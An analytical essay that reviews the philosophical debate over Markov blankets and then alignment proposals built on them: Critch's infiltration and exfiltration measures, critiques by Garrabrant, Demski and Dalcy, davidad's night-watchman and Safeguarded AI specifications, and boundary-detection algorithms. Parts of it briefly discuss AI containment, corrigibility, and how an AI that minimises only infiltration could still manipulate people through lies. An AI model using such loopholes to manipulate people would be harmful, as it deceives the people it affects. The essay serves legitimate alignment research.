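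Some realists reply that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy mark out living or cognitive things. The Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is a counterexample. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that one can describe the governor as minimising free energy through perception and action. Other researchers have described the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions in similar ways. A realist could accept that governors and planets are cognitive systems, but few would want to.

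The reply is also circular, because showing that a system minimises free energy in this sense requires first dividing states into sensory, active, internal and external. Kirchhoff and colleagues' requirement that a system have a model of the future would exclude the governor, as it does the pendulum clocks, but again the blanket plays no part in the exclusion.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" closes with a dilemma. One can accept the Markov blanket as a technical device that picks out which variables matter to an inference, which is scientifically useful but has not yet led to any philosophically interesting conclusion about life or cognition. Or one can add stronger metaphysical assumptions about the mathematical structure of reality, under which the blanket is a literal boundary between agent and environment. "Doing the maths" can't justify those assumptions, so they need an independent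 argument, which according to the paper nobody had yet offered.

### One kind of blanket or two

Ramstead argued in *The empire strikes back* that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object, a statement of conditional independence, which modellers use in different settings.

Thomas Parr made the same case with an example. Three beads sit on a line, joined by two springs. Given the position of the middle bead, the positions of the outer two are independent, so the middle bead is a blanket in the ordinary statistical sense. The springs also push beads apart when they come too close, so an outer bead is very unlikely to be where the middle one is. The blanket is therefore also a spatial boundary. Parr concluded that a spatial boundary requires a special kind of model but no special kind of blanket.

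This shows that one blanket can be both statistical and physical. But in a string of a hundred beads, each of the 98 between the ends separates the beads on its left from those on its right, so all 98 would be blankets by Parr's standard. Nothing in the mathematics makes any one of them the edge of an agent.

Bruineberg and his coauthors answered the claim that there is only one kind of blanket with "a resounding no". They wrote that a Pearl blanket is just a statement of conditional independence, while a Friston blanket adds a steady state and restrictions on which parts may influence which. They also pointed out an inconsistency in Friston's position. In his commentary, he gave the present, which separates the past from the future, as an example of a Markov blanket. A year earlier, he and his coauthors had written that the present is not a blanket in the sense their steady-state theory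 requires.

The Friston blanket makes extra assumptions, but it is still a Markov blanket, just as a square is still a rectangle. Ramstead can be right about this without undermining the criticism, which concerns what people infer from a blanket. In his commentary, Friston asked whether the principle uses blankets "in an ontological sense" and answered yes.

### The realists' case

Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, gave the best defence of that answer. They hold that a scientific theory represents the world by sharing its structure. If a model's variables depend on each other in the way that parts of an organism and its surroundings do, then ascribing that structure to the organism is ordinary science, not a fallacy. They also used the map comparison to support their view. A hiker who reads contour lines correctly expects a steep climb and finds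 one, so the lines represent the terrain, though slightly more abstractly than a drawn river does.

This seems right, and it weakens the charge that moving from map to territory is a mistake in itself. Whether a particular blanket matches the structure of a particular organism is then an empirical question, as Kiefer and Hohwy say. But they also give up the use of blankets that the article had attacked. They value the free energy principle for its account of how systems maintain boundaries that someone has already identified, not as a way of telling organisms from their environments, "which we can do well enough without it".

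Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff concede less. They argue that "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" commits a "literalist fallacy" by assuming that a blanket can represent a real boundary only if the organism literally has a blanket. They point out that an idealised model can still be approximately true, and they think blankets can help where a boundary is in dispute, as when philosophers ask whether a mind extends into the tools a person uses. The paper's authors replied that they did not object to realism in general, and that the realist's problem of finding a stable, non-arbitrary match between model and system has nothing to do with literalism. The tool example doesn't solve that problem. Menary and Gillett note that Hohwy draws the blanket around the brain, while the philosopher Andy Clark lets it shift outwards as a person engages with the world, and that the formalism allows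 both.

Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz proposed replacing the three readings with a continuum from literalism to instrumentalism, with Pearl blankets towards the instrumentalist end and Friston blankets towards the realist end. Bruineberg and colleagues liked the continuum but rejected the placement. They said that a realist can use a Pearl blanket to help find real features of the world, and that an instrumentalist can use a Friston blanket. This clarification is sensible, but it changes their position, since the abstract of their preprint had proposed to distinguish "instrumental Pearl blankets and realist Friston blankets".

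### Cells that make their own boundaries

Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in *The emperor has no blanket!* that the article was too lenient in treating the search for real boundaries with blankets as a legitimate project that only needed more assumptions. In their view, the assumptions alone determine the boundaries. They imagine an animal that comes to a gap between two obstacles and must judge whether it can fit through. A modeller can describe the surroundings as two positions, from which the animal infers the size of the gap, or as a single gap, which the animal detects directly. Psychologists disagree about which description is right. The modeller has to choose one before computing any blanket, so the blanket can't settle the disagreement.

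Raja's group also pointed out that a cell makes its own membrane. A blanket can describe exchanges across the membrane, but it presupposes the membrane, and a theory of life should explain how the cell produces it. Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono made a similar point in *Who tailors the blanket?*, asking whether the boundary is already in the system or someone outside imposes it. Friston chose which of the soup's particles were internal, but no one makes that choice for a living cell.

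The authors largely agreed with these critics. They wrote that blankets can't define interesting boundaries if a scientist has to select the boundaries beforehand, and that a metaphysics of life or mind built on Friston blankets is "deeply problematic". They concluded that the emperor is naked, "or at least wearing a different costume each time that he appears". They suggested either cleaning up the concept or doing without it, and raised the possibility that science doesn't need the free energy principle at all. Researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning already use active inference, the theory of perception and action associated with the principle, mostly without Friston blankets.

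Kathryn Nave, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh, objected to the stability that a blanket seems to require. She pointed out that a cell membrane is in flux just like a candle flame, which Friston said has no blanket. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, the whole membrane turns over in about 4 to 10 minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would disappear long before the organism did.

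A defender can say that the blanket is an organisation that persists while its material changes, and algorithms that track moving blankets now make this easier to model. Nave replies that someone must then identify that organisation amid the changing material, and it is then unclear what the blanket adds. She also thinks the comparison with machines leaves out what is distinctive about life. The beam between two coupled pendulums is still there when they stop swinging, but a cell's membrane falls apart when the cell stops working, because the cell's activity was continually rebuilding it.

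Nave has since published a book-length critique of the principle, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). *A Matter of Time* (June 2026) keeps blankets only as redescriptions of an organisation that researchers must establish by other means. Kiefer and Hohwy had conceded something close to this in 2022 while defending blankets.

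## Boundaries for AI alignment: Critch's directed Markov blanket and its critics, 2022 to 2026

Someone who wants an AI system to leave people alone has to define where a person ends in terms a machine can apply, even if, as Kiefer and Hohwy said, people can tell organisms from their environments well enough without Markov blankets. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch offered a modified Markov blanket for this purpose in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He published it on LessWrong, an online forum where people in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, often post their work.

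### A norm that doesn't depend on preferences

Many approaches to alignment try to make an AI do what people prefer. But preferences differ between people and change over time, and others can usually infer them only from behaviour. Critch expects boundaries to be easier to agree on, because observers with different values could in principle measure the same flow of information across them. He suggests that colonies of living things tend to develop conventions for respecting one another's boundaries, whatever else their members want. He labels this speculation and suspects a theorem behind it, but gives no proof.

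Critch's precedent is the Belmont Report, an American code of ethics for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect people's autonomy. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that already operates under such a norm.

Critch lists eight alignment problems that a good definition might help with. One is containment, or confining an AI to a "box" from which it can influence the world only through specific channels. Another is corrigibility, or building an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In Critch's terms, a corrigible AI opens its own boundary to them. A third is impact regularisation, which penalises an AI for side effects and so needs a measure of harmful change to the environment.

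### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each depends only on the one before. He splits the complete state of the world at each step into four parts, which correspond closely to Friston's:

| Symbol | Critch's term | Friston's term | In a person, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Viscera | Internal states | Brain and organs |
| A | Active boundary | Active states | Muscles and voice |
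| P | Passive boundary | Sensory states | Eyes, ears and skin |
| E | Environment | External states | Everything else |

The four parts must account for everything in the world without overlapping, but they need not be separate regions of space. A and P together form the boundary. Critch measures how well it works with two quantities, in which a prime marks the next time step:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

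Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I is conditional mutual information, and Agg combines its values over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment would help an observer predict the next viscera and active boundary, if the observer already knew the current viscera and boundary. The first formula omits P′ because the environment is supposed to affect the passive boundary. Exfiltration measures how much the viscera affect the outside without going through the active boundary.

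Suppose the viscera and the environment are one bit each, and a fresh coin toss sets the environment bit at every step. Half the time, the next viscera bit copies the environment bit directly, and otherwise it is an independent coin toss. An observer who knows the environment bit can guess the next viscera bit correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one who doesn't. Knowing the environment bit reduces the uncertainty about the next viscera bit from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so infiltration is 0.19 bits.

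If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so he calls them "approximate" directed Markov blankets.

The measures are hard to apply because they use the complete state of the world. If an observer records only part of a person's passive boundary, whatever enters through the rest will look like infiltration. Even in a simulation, Pearson had to reduce his chemical spots to a few averages, because estimates of conditional mutual information become much less accurate as the number of variables grows.

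### Decision rules, crossings and violations

Critch defines a living system as having a boundary and a decision-making process, carried out by the viscera and boundary, that keeps the arrangement going. He represents this process as a decision rule, a function that takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The environment can affect the rule's output only through the boundary, so the rule describes the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A rule fits well over a period if its total error stays small, which means the boundary has stayed mostly intact and the system's own choices haven't made the rule inapplicable.

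This error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how good its decisions are. One error measure Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. With that measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. In the example, the best available rule predicts a fair coin, and its error is 0.19 bits.

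So the decision rule adds less than its name suggests. Beyond low infiltration, it mainly requires that a single rule keep fitting over time. A rock seems to pass this test, since a simple rule about how its surface affects its interior would fit for centuries. The formula does not exclude the rock, although Critch avoids the word "agent" and says he is describing living systems.

The decision rule matters more in Critch's distinction between crossing a boundary and violating it. In his example, two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and Bailey opens up according to that rule, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

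Measuring infiltration can't capture this distinction, because the DNA enters either way. A lie causes no infiltration, however much damage it does, because it reaches its victim through the ears, which belong to the passive boundary. An AI that minimised only infiltration could therefore still manipulate people. To rule that out, its designers would need to specify a person's decision rule and when an outside influence has broken it, and Critch leaves that open.

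### The same chain, with a different answer

Critch found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision or an action, so he built his definition from Pearl's causal diagrams. The main mathematical difference is that Friston's condition compares the inside and outside at the same instant, while Critch's compares the outside now with the inside one step later.

This changes the result for the three-variable chain, in which η influences b and b influences μ. If the chain advances in time steps of 0.1, the partial correlation between η and μ given b is about −0.20, so the chain still fails Friston's test. But the next value of μ depends only on the current μ and b, plus fresh noise. With b as a passive boundary, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

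Some of Friston's allies have come close to this view. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* also relies on blankets over whole paths rather than blankets in the steady state.

Critch's version has its own weakness, because its result depends on the length of the time step. If an observer looks at the original continuous chain only once per unit of time, η has time to act on μ through b between observations, and infiltration is about 0.12 bits. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for the size of the time steps but doesn't consider it crucial. It seems crucial for his measures, since a boundary with no infiltration over a millisecond may have some over an hour.

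He also gives three reasons for not treating organisms as minimisers of free energy. Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising. Organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and use it for goals of their own, which he thinks a theory of energy minimisation does not account for. And he thinks organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

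The first reason is a fair objection to anyone who uses free energy as a literal account of an organism's goals, but it applies less to Friston's "as if" version. The second seems to confuse variational free energy with physical energy, since an animal can lower the former while using a lot of the latter. The third is closer to Friston's view than it sounds, because he defines surprisal relative to the states a system must keep returning to in order to persist. The disagreement is over whether those states or the decision rule should define what persists.

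### Active, passive or both

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, praised the post for tracking the direction of influence, which he had previously treated as symmetric. But he thought the division of the boundary into active and passive parts was wrong. He would define the active part as the smallest part containing all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest containing all the information flowing from the environment. The two could then overlap.

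Critch replied that one could keep them apart by calculating whether the viscera or the environment has more control over each feature, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant answered that some features would seem to be controlled by both or neither, and that forcing each into one category was too approximate for his taste.

Assigning a variable to the active or the passive boundary changes the measured infiltration and exfiltration. For example, blood flow and wind both affect a person's skin temperature. If skin temperature belongs to the active boundary, a cold wind causes infiltration. If it belongs to the passive boundary, the wind causes none, but a blush causes exfiltration. An AI instructed to minimise infiltration would therefore treat the same wind differently depending on how its designers had classified skin temperature.

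Garrabrant also disliked that the boundaries were built from physical nodes and persisted along a single line of time, though he admitted he mostly didn't know how to do better.

### The grasshopper

A year later, Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presented an objection that he credited to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a graph, but agents move. Suppose each node describes a small region of space at one moment, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. If the set of nodes covers both landing places, it will include empty air whichever way the grasshopper hops, and if it covers neither, it will miss the grasshopper after the hop.

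Whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the whole probability distribution, not on a single outcome, so the blanket's location can't depend on which way the grasshopper hops. A modeller could avoid the problem by giving the grasshopper its own node, wherever it happens to be. But the modeller would then have to identify the grasshopper before finding its blanket, and Bruineberg and colleagues had already objected to this circularity.

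John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, replied that Demski had defined blankets too narrowly. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two other parts of the world independent, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever the grasshopper is", and does not have to be a set of nodes in the original graph. Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed. He wrote that his argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

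The retraction leaves two difficulties, both raised in the discussion under the post. Wentworth granted that the simplest use of blankets misses something about where the agent is. Demski pointed out that a person can know that surface temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

The other difficulty is causal. In a causal graph, an arrow from a sensory node to an internal one means that changing the first would change the second. It is less clear what it means to change "the surface temperature, wherever the grasshopper is", because that variable refers to one patch of space if the grasshopper goes left and another if it goes right. Demski noted that Critch wants to talk about a system's inputs and outputs, which arbitrary random variables don't automatically provide. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a second, higher-level causal model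 whose interventions must match interventions on the physical one.

The original objection applies less to Critch's definition than Demski assumed. Critch's V, A, P and E can be any functions of the world's state, so they can follow a grasshopper. But he computes infiltration from the probabilities of what happens, and we can't always infer from these what would happen if something were different.

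### Prodding instead of watching

Dalcy, a LessWrong contributor, reached a similar conclusion while considering how to find boundaries in Lenia, a family of simulations in which lifelike patterns glide across a grid. Infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world, which someone has to choose. In a world containing only one glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing the world would show little infiltration or exfiltration because so little happens. A glider seems to have a real boundary because it would survive various disturbances, such as a bullet, but the measure reflects this only if the histories include bullets.

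The choice matters a lot in the two-bit example. Infiltration falls from 0.19 bits to 0.008 if the environment bit is 1 on only one step in a hundred, and to zero if it is always 0, even though the mechanism that copies the bit is the same in every case. A person who is defenceless against a rare attack could therefore appear to have an almost perfect boundary.

Dalcy's remedy is to start from a causal model of the world's stable mechanisms, such as guns that fire or food that runs short, and to test boundaries by intervening. In the example, setting the environment bit to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that the next viscera bit is 1 from 25% to 75%, however rarely the environment bit is 1 without intervention.

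This seems the better way to define a boundary meant to protect someone, and it fits the exception that Bruineberg and colleagues made for networks that researchers can test by intervention. Someone still has to choose which interventions count, because no boundary survives all of them. Dalcy hopes that a model of the mechanisms would settle this by showing which disturbances can occur. An AI also should not find people's boundaries by breaching them, so it would need a causal model good enough to predict the results of interventions.

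### Boundaries as safety specifications

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had the most ambitious plan for using boundaries. He was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of about £50 million funded by the British research agency ARIA. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees of safety. Such guarantees need a specification of what counts as safe, and Dalrymple hoped boundaries would provide part of it.

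In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), Dalrymple says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees with Lakin that Markov blankets are a natural way to locate the boundaries that matter. He also agrees that protecting those boundaries won't be enough for safety, and that things like clean air and water probably need separate specifications.

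He had earlier proposed a "night watchman", a single powerful AI that would guarantee everyone's basic security and do nothing else. It would judge outcomes by the worst violation of any citizen's boundaries. Lakin collected this proposal in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*.

Even a perfect night watchman AI would do less than many people want. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports Dalrymple's view that such a system could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the Markov blanket. A critic there doubts that any finite list of prohibitions would protect humanity and thinks an AI that followed only such rules could produce a dystopia.

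Surgery raises the opposite problem, because an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient wanted it removed. Dalrymple thought the solution was what he called Critch's "boundary protocols", which would let people consent to a crossing, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. He also called the single clock in Critch's formalism "clearly inadequate" and preferred to record only which events can causally precede which others.

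Safeguarded AI has since shifted its focus to mathematical tools and cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on a gatekeeper for powerful AI had become less likely. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This doesn't require finding a Markov blanket, but someone still has to say which outcomes are harmful.

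### Algorithms that look for boundaries

Other researchers have tried to find boundaries in data, though so far only in simulated toy systems. In Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for tracking moving boundaries, an element labeled as object must be relabeled as boundary before it can be labeled as environment. The object's hidden variables can affect those of the environment only through those of the boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the model of how the variables change.

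Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that blankets alone can't identify objects, because every element has one at every moment. They therefore use Occam's razor to choose the division that gives the simplest good description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each simulation and reported the run with the best score.

In a simulation of a burning fuse, the best solution labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and these labels moved with the flame along the fuse. This answers Friston's early claim that a flame can't have a blanket, as long as the blanket can move. Other runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored worse.

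The algorithm's divisions of Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another, were less clear. In the most common solution, the object was whichever balls were moving, on either side. In the next most common, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the cradle both ways.

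Beck and Ramstead's last two tests show that the labels need not correspond to things. In the Lorenz system, a single point moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labeled the point "object" on one loop and "environment" on the other. In a simulated cell, it found five objects, but two of them, a simple membrane and a complex membrane, were stages in the development of the same membrane. They say that good labels are useful for prediction and compression and needn't have metaphysical significance. That is reasonable for physics, but a safety rule that protects objects requires the membrane to remain the same object as it grows.

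Luca Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) extended the algorithm to product design by adding requirements for what an object's surface must do. In his simulations, when the data were weak, the requirements largely determined which kind of boundary the algorithm found. A designer may want this, but it is a warning for alignment, because the goals of whoever runs such an algorithm can shape the boundary it finds.

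In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket. The next internal and external states must be independent, given the current internal and blanket states, except for a small leak, ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once the groups pass, it sorts the variables in each into sensory, active and internal. The test is weaker than Critch's condition in one respect. In the two-bit example, the viscera copy the current environment bit half the time, but the program would find no leak because the next environment bit is a new coin toss.

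Zarncke tried the program on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. It misclassified variables that rarely changed, so he altered the controllers to change state more often. It counted several solar panels that responded identically to sunlight as a single agent. He has not yet implemented his proposals for measuring agents' memories, goals and cooperation, and he says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data. A hidden common cause could lead to wrong results, and the computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables.

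The most worrying result for alignment is that agents quickly merged into one when they interacted or shared resources. Zarncke considers this correct under a strict blanket condition, since these agents are not independent. But people most need protection from the AI systems they deal with, and such an algorithm might treat a person and the assistant they consult all day as a single agent.
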